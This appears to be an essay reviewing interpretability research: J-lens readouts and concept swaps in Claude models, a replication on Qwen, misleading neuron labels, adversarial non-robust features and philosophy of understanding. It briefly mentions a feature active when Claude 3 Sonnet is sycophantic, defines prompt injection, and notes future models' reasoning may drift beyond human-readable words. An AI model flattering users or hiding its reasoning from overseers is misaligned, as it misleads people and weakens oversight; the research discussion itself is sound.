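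This result is partly built into the method, because the lens picks out directions that make a model more likely to say particular tokens. The spider sentence is a better test, since the model never says "spider". At the middle layers, "spider" appeared in the readout. The researchers replaced it with "ant" using

h′ = h + V(σ(c) − c)

The two columns of V are the J-lens vectors for "spider" and "ant", c lists how much of each the activations contain, and σ swaps the two amounts. Activations that contain 5 of "spider" and 1 of "ant" end up with 1 of "spider" and 5 of "ant", and everything else stays the same. After this swap, the model's answer changed from 8 to 6.

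Across 50 questions with an unstated middle step, such swaps made the expected new answer the most likely one in 70% of trials for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and in 54% for the smaller Haiku 4.5. Swapping the middle step took effect about 17% earlier in the layers than swapping the answers themselves, so the model apparently used "spider" before it computed "8". This is evidence against the possibility that the swap changes the answer directly because the vector for "spider" contains a little of "8".

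The researchers also built vectors for the middle steps without the J-lens, by averaging activations from other prompts that implied the same concept. The J-space component typically explained 10–15% of these vectors' variance. Swapping this component changed the answer in 61% of 90 questions, compared with 28% when they swapped the rest of the vector. When they swapped the rest but held the relevant J-space amounts fixed, the answer changed in 6% of questions.

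The model can also use one pattern to answer different kinds of questions. The same swap of "France" for "China" changed its answers about the country's capital, language and continent. But across 16 such questions about countries, months, animals and number words, swaps worked in only 76 of 192 trials, or 101 when the researchers doubled the strength of the swaps. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) gives a possible reason why one pattern can affect so many answers: in some parts of the network, about a hundred times as many components read from or write to J-space patterns as read from or write to ordinary ones.

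In these experiments, the part of the activity tied to words had most of the effect. But a small share of variance isn't necessarily a small share of information. The experiments tested only whether the model represented a spider or an ant, and the rest of the activity may contain other details about the spider.

### What survives when researchers suppress the J-space

To see what the model can do without these patterns, Gurnee and colleagues removed the ten most active J-lens vectors at each position from the activations across a band of layers. They kept any vector whose token was among the model's ten most likely next tokens, so that the removal would interfere with the model's reasoning more than with its choice of output.

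The model still wrote fluently. It was nearly as accurate as before at answering multiple-choice questions, judging sentiment, finding the odd one out and extracting answers from a passage. With the strongest suppression, its accuracy on questions with an unstated middle step fell almost to zero. It also did worse than an intact Haiku 4.5 at summarising, translating, completing analogies, decoding a simple cipher and writing sonnets.

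Some of these losses may have causes other than impaired reasoning, since small errors can accumulate more in a sonnet than in a multiple-choice answer. But that can't explain the losses on questions with a middle step, because their answers are short. Arithmetic word problems also suggest that the J-space holds intermediate results, because suppression hurt the model's performance much less when it could write out its working than when it had to answer at once.

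Dehaene and Naccache, neuroscientists who wrote another of the commentaries, suggested further tests. In one, a passage mentions croissants, the Louvre and a famous iron tower, and the model must either name the country it implies or name a different one. Removing "France" from the early layers of the J-space's working range hardly affected the model's ability to name France when asked to, but made it about five times as likely to name France when it was supposed to avoid it. In a preliminary test, the first word of a sequence determined the last, so a sequence that began with "violin" ended with "river". Suppressing the J-space impaired the model's predictions when many words separated the two, but not when they were adjacent.

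A word can appear in the readout without affecting what the model is doing. Gurnee and colleagues gave the model a passage in Spanish and swapped its representation of "Spanish" for "French". The model then said the language was French, and when asked for a famous author who wrote in it, named Victor Hugo instead of García Márquez. But it still continued the passage in fluent Spanish and noticed a French sentence that the researchers had inserted. "Spanish" appeared in the readouts about equally often in all these tasks, so a researcher could not tell from the readout alone whether the model was using it.

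### Counting without a number in the readout

Tracking line length is a clearer example of computing without words. Claude 3.5 Haiku represents the character count as a position along a curve. Gurnee and colleagues looked for the same count in the J-space of Sonnet 4.5, using three tasks with the same passage.

When the model continued one such passage, it broke the line in about the right place, but no numbers appeared in the readout. Replacing every count in the forties with one in the sixties had no effect on the line break. When the researchers asked how long the lines were, numbers appeared at 20 positions and the model answered 46. The same replacement changed its answer to 65. When they asked only for the first letter of the count, numbers appeared at even more positions, although the model never had to write one. It answered F, and the replacement changed its answer to S.

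The results were similar across 11 passages. The model had the count in every task, but put it into a form tied to number words only when the task required reporting the count or using it in an unusual way.

This is good evidence that a language model can compute with something it does not put into words, but not that words can't express it, since "46 characters" expresses the count. The same applies to grammar. The model correctly predicted an adjective for a gap that called for one, but the word "adjective" appeared in the readout only when the question asked for the part of speech.

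Most features outside the J-space seem to be of this kind. When researchers compared J-lens vectors with features from a sparse autoencoder, only a small fraction of the features pointed in similar directions. The rest mostly dealt with syntax and low-level bookkeeping, such as tracking position in a text. A linguist could describe many of these features, but the model may not need to.

Small numbers are harder to classify. Of the four kinds of concept in the swapping experiment, number words were the least active in the J-space and the hardest to swap. Gurnee and colleagues suggest the model may calculate with small numbers outside the J-space, or represent them in its working memory in directions that don't match the number tokens. The number dials that Feucht and colleagues found in Llama 3.1 8B show what such a representation could look like, though Claude may use something else.

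### Concepts that have no token of their own

Researchers can use the J-lens to name a concept only if the vocabulary has a single token for it. "Prompt injection", an attack that hides instructions in text a model reads, appears as the separate tokens "prompt" and "injection", and the researcher has to notice that they belong together. Other concepts may be spread over so many tokens that nobody would recognise them.

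A group of tokens in the readout can also stand for one idea, rather than a separate thought for each token. After the model had read only the word "shark" in a list, its readout included "whale", "fish", "swimming", "submarine" and "ocean". With a list of 80 words from one category, nearly all 80 appeared after the first few items, including words the model had not yet read. With unrelated words, the readout held only about six of the words already read at any one time. Gurnee and colleagues reasonably conclude that the model was using the vectors for the category's members to represent the category itself, rather than remembering dozens of separate animals.

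In the third commentary, Butlin, Shiller, Plunkett and Long imagine a "W-space" of the representations that the model really uses in this way. It might have one representation for "dog", where the vocabulary has separate tokens for "Dog", "DOG" and the French "chien". It might also have one for "sheepdog", and separate ones for a dog that does something and a dog that something happens to. The J-space could match part of the W-space well enough to produce the experimental results, yet leave out much of the rest.

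A list of words can't show whether a dog bites somebody or somebody bites the dog. Gurnee and colleagues make the same point about a readout containing "spider", "legs" and "eight", which doesn't show how the three are related. These relations are easy to state in a sentence, so the problem is the form of the readout, not language. Natural-language autoencoders can produce sentences that express them, though they may also produce false ones.

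Some J-lens readouts make no sense to the researchers, who don't know whether the cause is noise in the averaging, concepts without a token, or real content they fail to recognise. Nearly all readouts from roughly the first third of the layers are like this. Those layers may contain nothing that the model could report, or they may be too far from the output for the J-lens to read.

There is some direct evidence that the J-lens only approximates the directions the model uses. At the start of the J-space's working range, the next layer amplified the autoencoder features most closely aligned with the J-space even more strongly than it amplified J-lens vectors. The researchers infer that those features may be closer to the model's own directions.

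The J-lens starts from a list of tokens and describes whatever it finds in tokens, so it could not have discovered a purely visual or spatial thought. The swapping experiments partly answer this objection, because they also tested the remainder, which did little on its own. But every concept in those experiments had a name. Nobody has run the same comparison for a concept that people can recognise from pictures but can't name, and the remainder might matter more there.

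### What Nanda could and could not repeat

Most of this evidence comes from Anthropic's own models, which makes Nanda's replication valuable. He and two colleagues built a J-lens for Qwen 3.6 27B, an openly available model, from just 25 short texts. He reports that the core claims held up. He is persuaded that models have some kind of working memory for intermediate results, and he regards the J-space as a useful approximation to it.

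The individual results were more mixed. Swapping concepts had a weak effect on what the model reported, and telling it to keep something in mind had a moderate one. The tests on translation and spelling mistakes succeeded, but those on rhyme and arithmetic failed. Nanda says the failures may be due to an experimental error or to the weaker model.

Results were ambiguous for questions with a middle step. Swapping the middle concept worked to some extent, but swapping the answer always worked better. Nanda suggests how a model might answer without using the middle step. The vector for "Paris" may be roughly the vector for "France" plus a general direction for capital cities. Given a question about the capital of the country that makes champagne, a model could compute "something French" and "a capital" at the same time and add them. Changing "France" would still change the answer, because the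 vectors for "France" and "Paris" are similar, even if the model never used "France" as a step.

Nanda doesn't think this explains the results for Claude, where swapping the middle concept was more effective than swapping the answer at the layers where you would expect it to be. He suspects his own questions were too easy. Even so, the evidence for the most important claim here, that models reason through unspoken words, still comes mainly from Claude.

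Qwen is a good example of how the vocabulary limits what a researcher can see. It has many Chinese tokens, some of which stand for a whole phrase. On ambiguous sentences, Nanda's team found tokens meaning "what does this mean" and "this sentence" in the readout. For instance, they appeared after the first line of what might be a poem, shortly before "song" or "poem". These tokens were much less common when the researchers added text that made the meaning clear.

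They then pushed the activations away from these tokens while the model read "A boiled egg every morning is hard to beat." Without this change, the model had recognised the pun on "beat", but with it, the model praised eggs as a nutritious breakfast. Similar changes made it less likely to continue a rhyme or to play along with a request for wordplay. Nanda calls the findings preliminary. The team tested only two prompts of each kind, chosen because the tokens were prominent in them. Removing the tokens, rather than pushing the activations away from them, had little effect.

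If the finding is right, the model represents something like "work out what kind of text this is". Nanda suspects that English-centred models represent this too, but the J-lens can't show it because English has no single token for the idea. Two models could therefore represent the idea in similar ways, but only one would seem to have put it into words.

### Why might words have a special role?

Gurnee and colleagues accept that their account may be incomplete and that the model's working memory may contain more than the J-space. But they also offer two explanations for why representations tied to words might really be privileged in language models.

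A language model can only produce tokens, so whatever it computes must eventually affect its choice of words. This makes it convenient to store intermediate results in a form that later layers can easily turn into words. People also act with their bodies, which may be why they can keep an intended movement or the layout of a room in mind without describing it.

The other explanation involves the input as well as the output. A language model writes tokens and mostly reads tokens too, so it may be simplest to use them for what comes in between. The brain, by contrast, receives light and sound and sends commands to muscles, so it has to translate between very different forms, and neither is an obvious choice for everything in between.

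Both explanations fit a model that reads and writes only text, but they predict different things for a model that also takes images as input and still answers only in words. Its working memory should be less verbal than the text-only model's if the input matters too, and equally verbal if only the output matters.

When Sonnet 4.5, a model of this kind, was shown a picture of a face, the readout included words identifying it as a face. Gurnee and colleagues also cite earlier work that decoded image patches inside vision-language models into words. So a model can turn an image into a form tied to words, as the output-based explanation would suggest. But these methods can only return words, so the readout could be "face" even if the same activations also contained information about the tilt of the head or the exact spacing of the eyes.

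Gurnee and colleagues use the explanation based on output to predict that language models that can generate images could develop a visual part of their working memory. To look for it, a researcher would have to extend the J-lens to measure how a change in activations affects the images a model later draws as well as the words it later writes. A direction might then correspond to a curve of a certain shape in a certain place, and the natural way to show its meaning would be to draw the curve.

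Finding such a direction would not be enough, because the model might represent the curve without using it, as the Spanish passage shows. Suppose the model has to work out how a shape would look when rotated and choose the matching drawing from four. The researcher could replace the model's activity for the original shape with its activity for the mirror image. If the model then chose the mirror-image drawing, and replacing words such as "left" and "right" in the J-space did not have the same effect, she would have good evidence that it was reasoning with something visual.

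A model might also come to rely less on words without generating images. Today's models usually write out the steps of long reasoning, but Nanda notes that future ones may pass vectors from one step to the next instead. After a lot of training, those vectors could drift away from the directions that correspond to human language. The J-lens would still return a ranked list of tokens for each vector, but readers might no longer learn much from the list about what the model was computing.

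## When do examples mislead, and can some representations not be grasped at all?

Anyone who learns a meaning from examples has to guess what the examples have in common. The philosopher W. V. O. Quine made this difficulty famous in *Word and Object* (1960) with the case of a linguist studying a language that nobody has translated. A rabbit runs past, and a speaker says "gavagai". The linguist writes down "rabbit", but the word might also mean "animal", "white" or "running". If the speaker later says "gavagai" about a brown rabbit sitting still, the linguist can rule out "white" and "running".

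Some of Quine's alternatives are harder to rule out. "Gavagai" might mean "undetached rabbit part" or "brief stage in the life of a rabbit". Wherever there is a rabbit, there are also rabbit parts and rabbit stages, so pointing at more rabbits doesn't help. This matters less to a researcher who wants to predict when a unit will be active, because all of these meanings lead to the same predictions. Her practical problem is underdetermination, where a finite set of examples fits more than one meaning, and those meanings may lead to different predictions about cases she hasn't seen.

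### One neuron with three meanings

Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021), in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, found a clear case of misleading examples in BERT, an early language model. In each of several collections, they looked for the sentences that most strongly activated neuron 221 in the last layer. The top sentences from the question website Quora asked about the meaning of songs. Those from Wikipedia began with dates, such as 15 September 1940, and those from novels described somebody taking an object out of a pocket, coat or briefcase.

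Any one of these lists alone would have suggested a convincing label. To find out how common the problem is, the researchers had two people look for a pattern in each set of ten sentences without knowing which sets were random. Both found a pattern in 80% of the sets that most strongly activated a neuron, compared with 14% of the random sets. But the pattern usually depended on the collection the sentences came from, and each neuron had an average of 2.5 different patterns across four collections.

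Random directions in BERT's activation space did as well as neurons, with patterns in 82% of their sets of top-activating examples. A clear theme was therefore no evidence that a BERT neuron had a special role. In image networks, however, Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert found that random directions look interpretable less often than single units.

The main explanation is that BERT places similar sentences close together. If families sit together in a park, the ten people furthest north will probably include several relatives, but "north" doesn't mean that family. Each collection of sentences also occupies its own region of the space, so a different group of similar sentences lies furthest along the same direction in each one. People's eagerness to find patterns probably contributed too. One person recorded 40 patterns in 25 sets, while another recorded 23 in 40 sets.

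Some neurons did track something general. The researchers divided each collection into five levels of a neuron's activity and checked whether a given word became steadily more or less common as activity rose. This happened for 23% to 30% of neuron-word pairs within a single collection and for 1.9% in all four, which is still far more than chance would produce. The words were mostly very common ones, such as "can", "is" and "they", which a reader would be unlikely to notice in a list of ten sentences about songs.

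### What a non-member rules out

Ogata, Nishimura and Nakashima (2026), in *What Makes a Gavagai?*, tested whether models that handle both text and images can learn a visual concept from one member and a few non-members. They represent a concept as a set of properties, and the candidates that fit the examples are

H = {h ⊆ V(I⁺) : h ≠ ∅ and h ⊈ V(I⁻) for every non-member I⁻}

Here V(I) is the set of properties visible in an image I, and I⁺ is the member. A candidate h survives if no non-member has all of h's properties.

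Suppose the member is a cat-shaped animal with a scaly texture and a striped pattern. The concept could be any one of these properties or any combination of them, which gives 2³ − 1 = 7 candidates. Adding a scaly, striped, dog-shaped animal as a non-member rules out "scaly", "striped" and "scaly and striped". The four remaining candidates are the cat shape alone and the cat shape with scales, stripes or both.

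No other non-member can rule out the narrowest candidate, "cat-shaped, scaly and striped", because it would need to have all three properties. A second member could, such as a cat-shaped animal with plain fur. New members rule out meanings that are too narrow, but it takes non-members to rule out those that are too broad. People who see ten members and no non-members, as in Laina and colleagues' test, may therefore be unable to reject a hard negative.

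Ogata and colleagues gave the models only one member of each concept, but made the answer unique by defining each concept by a single property. When the prompt stated this and listed the three kinds of property, Gemini 4 Argon scored 90% and GPT-6.1 Terra scored 89%, compared with 50% for guessing. Without this information, they scored 75% and 71%. Ogata and colleagues conclude that the models have trouble working out which hypotheses to consider. However, some of the "wrong" answers may have been reasonable. The concept "cat-shaped and scaly" would fit every example a model had seen, but a model that chose it would lose marks for rejecting a furry cat.

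Having a correct list of properties was also not always enough to find the rule. Gemma 4 31B scored 67% from the images, 85% when the researchers gave it a correct list of the properties in each image, and 100% when they told it the rule. With the list, it was therefore still making mistakes in ruling out candidate rules.

A second test used photographs of 297 newly described species. GPT-6.1 Terra scored 98% when the non-members came from the same phylum as the new species, a very broad group, but 76% when they came from the same genus. Adding non-members generally helped, especially with closer relatives, but there is no guarantee that a few photographs are enough to identify a species.

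### People and models fill the gap differently

When examples don't settle a meaning, the learner has to rely on assumptions. *Would you still call this Dax?* (Tür, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) compared the assumptions of people and models by giving made-up names to 90 objects, such as "blomwich" for a chair. People and models saw the original object beside an altered version and rated from 1 to 7 whether both could have the name. Nobody had defined "blomwich", so there was no correct answer for the altered chair.

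The 30 people and five models broadly agreed about which changes mattered. Removing parts or distorting the shape lowered the ratings much more than changing the colour. But the models were more willing to keep using the name. Halfway through a series of 20 increasingly severe changes to an object's parts or shape, people's average rating was below 3, while most models' ratings were between 4 and 6. People also became much stricter about unfamiliar objects than about familiar ones, whereas the models treated them about the same.

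Some of this leniency may just be a tendency to agree. One model, Qwen2-VL, gave pairs of completely different objects a rating of 6 in 30% of cases. The models date from 2024 and 2025, so newer ones may be stricter.

Children learn words quickly partly because they make the same assumptions as the people around them, such as that objects with the same shape usually have the same name. A researcher looking at a unit's exemplars makes these assumptions too, but the network may not. If a unit responds to a texture that happens to occur on chairs, she will probably conclude that it responds to chairs.

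### Why more evidence never settles the matter completely

The usual remedies would all have helped with neuron 221. Using sentences from several collections would have shown that it doesn't respond only to questions about songs. A researcher could test the next idea with contrasting sentences, moving the date from the beginning of a sentence to the end to see whether the activation falls. She could also look at sentences that activate the neuron weakly, since the top ten may be unusual, as the clocks were for one of InceptionV1's curve units. She could then intervene on the neuron and see whether the model behaves as though the sentence had a different date.

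Each remedy narrows the possible interpretations, but none can reduce them to one. Suppose inputs differ in ten yes-or-no properties, which gives 2¹⁰ = 1,024 kinds of input. If a unit is either on or off for each kind, there are 2¹⁰²⁴ possible units. After testing 1,000 kinds, a researcher still has 2²⁴ possibilities, or nearly 17 million, because the unit could do anything on the remaining 24. But if she assumes that a single property turns the unit on, she has only ten candidates, and four well-chosen tests will identify the right one.

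Most of the narrowing comes from the assumption, which may be false. Geirhos and colleagues' altered networks, for example, had units that behaved normally on photographs but produced unrelated synthetic images. Interventions have the same problem, because a researcher can try only a finite number, and some may push the network into states it would never otherwise reach.

A researcher doesn't always need to narrow the candidates to one. Ogata and colleagues point out that if all the remaining candidates agree about a new image, a learner can classify it without knowing which candidate is right. For a driving system, a label that works for photographs of street scenes may be enough, even if nobody knows how the unit would respond to an X-ray.

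### Patterns that people can't see

A person can consider only the properties she notices. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, argue that image classifiers also use properties that people can't see. Their evidence comes from adversarial examples, inputs altered to make a network give the wrong answer. In a well-known case, a change too slight for people to notice makes a network classify a panda as a gibbon.

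Many researchers had treated such mistakes as flaws in the network. Ilyas and colleagues argue that the change often alters a pattern that really does help to classify ordinary photographs. They represent a pattern as a function f that gives each image x a number, scaled to have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. With two categories, the correct label y is 1 or −1. The pattern is useful if

E[y · f(x)] > 0

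where E is the average over images. It is robustly useful if this is still true after the most harmful small change δ to each image:

E[min_δ y · f(x + δ)] > 0

For example, suppose the first average is 0.5, but an invisible change can always shift f by 0.8 in the wrong direction. The second average is then −0.3, so the pattern points to the wrong category. The researchers call a pattern like this a useful, non-robust feature.

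To test whether classifiers learn from such patterns, they created a training set that looks mislabelled. For example, they might take a photograph of a dog and change the pixels slightly until an ordinary classifier classified it as "cat". They then labelled the picture "cat", although people would still see a dog. They trained a new network on these pictures alone and tested it on unaltered photographs with the correct labels.

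On CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten categories, the new network was right 63.3% of the time when the researchers had chosen the false labels at random. Guessing would give 10%, and a network trained on the original photographs scored 95.3%. The new network scored 43.7% in another version, where each category always received the same false label (every dog was labeled a cat, for example).

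The lower score is the stronger evidence because, in that version, every image that looked like a dog was labeled "cat", so a network that learned from the shape would have called real dogs cats. The network must have learned from the slight changes, and what it learned also worked on unaltered photographs.

Ilyas and colleagues conclude that as long as a model relies on such patterns, explanations of it can't be both meaningful to people and faithful to the model. They also warn that making explanations look natural can hide these patterns. Synthetic images carry this risk because the network may be using some of the fine patterns that regularisers suppress.

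### Are the invisible patterns real?

Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, replied that some adversarial examples exploit errors in one classifier rather than anything in the data. He constructed examples that don't fool other networks, and a new network can't learn to classify ordinary photographs from them. Ilyas and colleagues accept that such examples exist and claim only that useful invisible patterns are one cause of adversarial examples.

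Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, repeated the mislabelled-image result and measured how much of each kind of weakness an attack uses. For each network they attacked, they trained four others that differed only in their random starting point. Their score is

JS_Δ = JS(before, after) / ρ

JS measures how far the four networks' average answer changes when they receive the altered image instead of the original. ρ is the typical value of JS for two ordinary images from the two categories. A score near 1 means that the other networks also treat the altered image as belonging to a different category. A score near 0 suggests that the attack has found a bug in one network.

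Many of the weakest attacks exploited bugs, while stronger ones mostly changed predictive patterns. The two kinds also behaved differently when the images were slightly rotated, cropped or recoloured. Ordinary adversarial images kept their false label 95% of the time, but those designed not to fool other networks kept it only 4% of the time.

This distinction matters because a bug may have no meaning to discover. If people can't say what an image that exploits a bug has in common with a gibbon, the two may have nothing in common. A pattern is a much better candidate for something real that people can't grasp if independently trained networks all learn it and it helps them classify new photographs.

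The formal definition of a useful, non-robust feature can include patterns that people can partly see. *Two Examples of Useful, Non-Robust Features* (Goh, 2019) showed that such a feature can be a mixture of a robust visible pattern and a fragile useless one. For instance, the sum of an object's roundness and some meaningless pixel noise could meet the definition, although only the roundness helps with classification. Ilyas and colleagues reply that a network trained on their mislabelled images could not have succeeded by using such mixtures. Their experiment is therefore better evidence for invisible patterns than their definition is.

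### Can people guess what the classifier sees?

In *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, Zhou and Firestone (2019) asked people to predict a classifier's answers. Many of the pictures looked like abstract designs or television static, but the classifier had confidently identified them as objects such as a bagel or a robin. When people chose between the classifier's label and a random one for the abstract designs, they picked the classifier's label 74% of the time. In all eight experiments, most people did better than chance.

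Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (*What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, 2020) showed that this agreement between people and the network was weaker than it sounds. In one of Zhou and Firestone's experiments, people chose from 48 labels for each of 48 pictures. Zhou and Firestone reported that 88% of people agreed with the network more often than chance, but matching its label on just two pictures was enough to be counted. On average, people agreed with the network on 10% of the pictures, compared with 2% by guessing.

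People may also have been guessing from simple clues such as colour. One picture contained a bright orange curve, and the network had called it a volcano. "Volcano" is easy to choose if the other labels have nothing to do with orange curves, but harder if they are "lighter", "missile" and "table lamp". When Dujmović and colleagues used alternatives like these, people's agreement with the network fell from 50% to 28.5%, where chance was 25%. They also generated new static-like pictures, and people did no better than chance on any of them.

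So people can see some of what a classifier uses, but usually not enough to identify its answer. Neither study tested the nearly invisible changes that Ilyas and colleagues used. Zhou and Firestone doubt that anyone could see the gibbon in the altered panda, but they think this may be a limit of eyesight rather than of people's concepts, since some of the changes are too small to alter a single pixel on a screen.

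Dujmović and colleagues reply that eyesight can't be the whole explanation, because networks also make mistakes when an object's colour or pose changes, and people can see those changes clearly. These mistakes show that people and networks rely on different things. But people can easily understand that a network relies too much on colour, so the mistakes aren't evidence of a pattern that people can't grasp.

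If the change is hard to grasp mainly because it is too faint to see, a researcher could subtract the original photograph from the altered one and magnify the difference. In *Discussion and Author Responses* (2019), Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues thank commenters for visualising useful, non-robust features, so at least some of these patterns can be shown in a picture, though people might still see only noise at first.

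Practice might help. In Zhou and Firestone's experiment with static-like pictures, people became more accurate over the eight trials. But all eight pictures stayed available, so people may have improved by crossing off the ones they had already matched. A better test would be to train people on hundreds of magnified patterns, with feedback, and then check whether they could classify new ones.

### Three letters in a protein

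How well someone can interpret a feature from examples can depend heavily on their knowledge and tools, as with models of proteins. A protein is a chain of amino acids, which biologists write as a string of letters, and a protein language model learns from such strings. One of its features might be active on three letters in chymotrypsin, a digestive enzyme: H at position 57, D at position 102 and S at position 195. In subtilisin, a bacterial enzyme, the same feature might be active on D at position 32, H at position 64 and S at position 221.

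A layman sees these as a few letters scattered through two long strings, in a different order in each. A biologist can open the folded structures in a viewer and see that the three amino acids sit close together in both enzymes. She will recognise them as the catalytic triad, the group that lets these enzymes cut other proteins. The feature has a name, but it is hard to find from the strings alone.

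A layman using the viewer would see that the three amino acids are neighbours but wouldn't know why that matters. Without the viewer, even a biologist might not realise that letters so far apart in the sequence belong together. She could also be wrong about the feature, which might respond to the letters that usually surround the S rather than to the triad itself. Related proteins that have lost one of the three amino acids, and can no longer cut, would make good hard negatives for testing this.

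If the structure were new to science, as in Elhage and colleagues' AlphaFold example, no expert could recognise it at first. But chemists might learn it by comparing many folded proteins, much as the grandmasters studied AlphaZero's moves.

### How far does "ungraspable" depend on the observer?

Every pattern that a network computes can be completely described by the weights and arithmetic that produce it, so an ungraspable pattern is one that people couldn't understand however it was presented. That is very hard to prove, because someone with different training or a better instrument might succeed. Even the J-lens readouts that make no sense today might turn out to have a meaning.

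The best candidate for a pattern that no observer could grasp would be one with no useful summary. A CIFAR-10 photograph consists of 3,072 numbers, and a network could multiply each by a different weight and add up the results. If the weights had no simpler structure, a magnified picture of them would look like static even to an expert. If a dial displayed the total, people could use it to sort photographs accurately. But they would have learned only to read the dial, and couldn't sort the photographs without it.

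Ilyas and colleagues' experiment shows that some useful patterns are invisible to people looking at ordinary photographs, as bacteria were before the microscope. It doesn't show that classifiers use patterns that people can't grasp at all.

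## What counts as understanding a representation that has no words?

Suppose two people can tell, for any photograph, whether a certain unit will be active. One reads the answer off a dial connected to the unit. The other has studied examples and can tell by looking at the photograph, though she can't describe what she looks for. Most people would say that she understands something about the unit and that the person with the dial doesn't, but the difference is harder to explain.

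On the propositional view, understanding a representation means knowing true statements about it, so if someone can't describe what she sees, that counts against her understanding it. On the ability view, understanding it means being able to do certain things, such as predict when it will be active or use it, and describing it matters much less.

### Knowing true statements

Huth's definition requires that people can express a representation "simply and completely in words". This is a strict form of the propositional view, and it rules out understanding without words by definition. A looser form would allow any true statements, including long descriptions and formulas.

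The philosopher David Chalmers (2025) argues in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* that researchers should interpret AI systems in terms of propositional attitudes. A proposition is something that can be true or false, such as that it is hot outside, and an attitude is a relation to it, such as believing it or wanting it to be true. Knowing which concepts are active is not enough, because a system in which "kill" and "humans" are both active might be representing an instruction to kill humans or an instruction not to. Researchers also need to know the system's attitude to the complete proposition, which could be a goal, a belief or something the system is only supposing.

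Chalmers proposes building a "thought logging" system that would take an AI system's internal state and list the AI system's attitudes over time. For a chess program, the log might record the goal of winning, a probability of 0.8 that a certain queen move will win, and then the goal of making that move.

The word "propositional" in Chalmers's title describes what the AI system represents, and he doesn't claim that an interpreter can understand only through statements. He also allows for representations that aren't structured like sentences, such as a mouse's map-like representation of its surroundings, which can be accurate or inaccurate. Researchers could specify its content as a spatial structure, or as the set of ways the world could be if the map were accurate. Chalmers calls such states "generalized propositional attitudes".

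Some contents may be impossible to express in any language that people or the system use. Chalmers thinks logging them would require new notation, which might still capture them imperfectly. For rich perceptual content, such as a particular redness, he suggests either giving the interpreter the experience or settling for a less rich specification, such as a mathematical one.

Reading statements about what a representation means and experiencing it would give the interpreter different abilities. A paint company can specify a shade of red with three numbers, and a machine can mix the paint from them. But someone who has just seen the shade might be able to pick it out from five similar ones, which someone who has only read the numbers usually can't do. If an interpreter sometimes needs the experience, an accurate list of statements can still leave out part of what she needs.

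A true statement can also be ambiguous about what the model represents. Chalmers discusses a feature in Claude 3 Sonnet, found by Templeton and colleagues, that is active when the model is being sycophantic. People can be sycophantic without thinking about sycophancy, or even having the concept, so the feature may reflect a tendency in the model's behaviour rather than a concept it is using. "This feature is active during sycophancy" would be true in both cases.

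A more basic difficulty for the propositional view is that a network's weights and arithmetic already give researchers a complete set of true statements about it, and nobody thinks reading them out would amount to understanding. Knowing the right statement may not help either. In a study by Rosedahl and colleagues, students who were told that one category of discs was "more thick than tilted" sorted the discs no better than students who weren't told.

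### Being able to use it

The philosopher Gilbert Ryle distinguished knowing how from knowing that in *The Concept of Mind* (1949). A boy who can recite the rules of chess but can't make the right moves doesn't know how to play. Another boy may know how to play without being able to state the rules, if he makes only legal moves and objects when his opponent makes an illegal one.

Ryle also argued that intelligent action can't always come from consulting a statement first. People can choose and apply a rule well or badly, and if doing this well required consulting another rule, the process would never end.

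Jason Stanley and Timothy Williamson have defended the opposite position, that knowing how is a kind of knowing that. On their account, a cyclist knows that a certain way of riding a bicycle is a way for her to ride, even if she can only show which way she means. This narrows the disagreement, because even if the cyclist knows a fact, nobody could learn to ride from the sentence "this is a way to ride a bicycle".

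The ability view needs some restriction, or the person with the dial would count as understanding the unit. Anyone with a computer can also predict a network's output perfectly by running it. In *Understanding Scientific Understanding* (2017), the philosopher Henk de Regt suggests a useful one. He holds that a theory is intelligible to scientists if they can recognise its characteristic consequences without exact calculations. Someone who thinks of a gas as many moving molecules can see that heating it in a sealed container will raise the pressure, because the molecules will hit the walls harder and more often.

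De Regt was writing about scientific theories, which scientists state in words and equations, so he was not defending understanding without words. But people can pass his test with a picture. Someone who has seen the drawing of a curve unit in InceptionV1 can predict, without multiplying any weights, that the unit will respond less if she rotates the photograph and that another unit in the family will respond in its place. She could do the same for a shape with no name.

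A person can predict a network's answers quickly and still be wrong about how it works. Feucht and colleagues found that Llama 3.1 8B uses addition, not rotation, to work out which month is six months after August. Someone who pictures the model moving around a circle of months will still correctly predict that it answers "February".

### Grasping an accurate explanation

Some philosophers of science combine the two views and say that someone understands a phenomenon when she grasps an accurate explanation of it. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, apply this idea to neural networks. The explanation has to be true of the network, and a person has to be able to grasp it.

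Ayonrinde and Jaburi connect understanding with compression, which means using regularities in information to state it more briefly. For example, a table could list a model's correct answers to 49 questions about adding one to seven days to a weekday, but one rule also gives them all: number the days from 0 to 6, add, and subtract 7 if the total is 7 or more. If the 49 answers were random, no short rule would reproduce them and there would be nothing to understand. But they don't treat every compression as an explanation. A zip file, for instance, is shorter than the original document but usually harder to understand.

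A short rule can give the right answers without describing what the model does. Ayonrinde and Jaburi therefore distinguish two kinds of faithfulness. An explanation is behaviourally faithful if it gives the same outputs as the model. It is explanatorily faithful, for a given range of inputs, to the extent that

sᵢ ≈ xᵢ at each layer i

where xᵢ stands for the model's activations at that layer and sᵢ for the activations that the explanation implies. Rotation and addition both lead from August to February, so both are behaviourally faithful when the model answers correctly. Only addition implies that the activations should contain the sum of 8 and 6 partway through, as they did.

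This standard suits explanations of how a model computes something. Ayonrinde and Jaburi want an explanation detailed enough to run, like an outline of a computer program, with no gaps between cause and effect. A row of photographs shows what a unit responds to but implies nothing about the steps inside the network, so the standard doesn't apply to it.

For that question, Ayonrinde and Jaburi adapt three conditions from the philosopher Jacqueline Harding. A pattern of activity represents a property if

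- it carries information about the property, so that a probe can detect the property from the pattern;
- the model uses this information, so that removing it makes the model do worse;
- the pattern can misrepresent, so that a researcher who inserts it where the property is absent can make the model treat the property as present.

A property can meet these conditions without having a name, but somebody must be able to tell which inputs have it. Otherwise, nobody could train the probe or recognise a misrepresentation. If a category of images can't be put into words, volunteers who have learned it from examples could sort the inputs, and researchers could use the results to help establish claims about the network.

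Ayonrinde and Jaburi also hold that the best explanation depends on who wants it and what for. A person's existing concepts affect what she can grasp, so a biologist and a layman looking at a protein may understand different things. Her purpose affects how much precision she needs. Someone who wants to nudge a model's behaviour may need only a rough account, which would be useless for guaranteeing the safety of a critical system.

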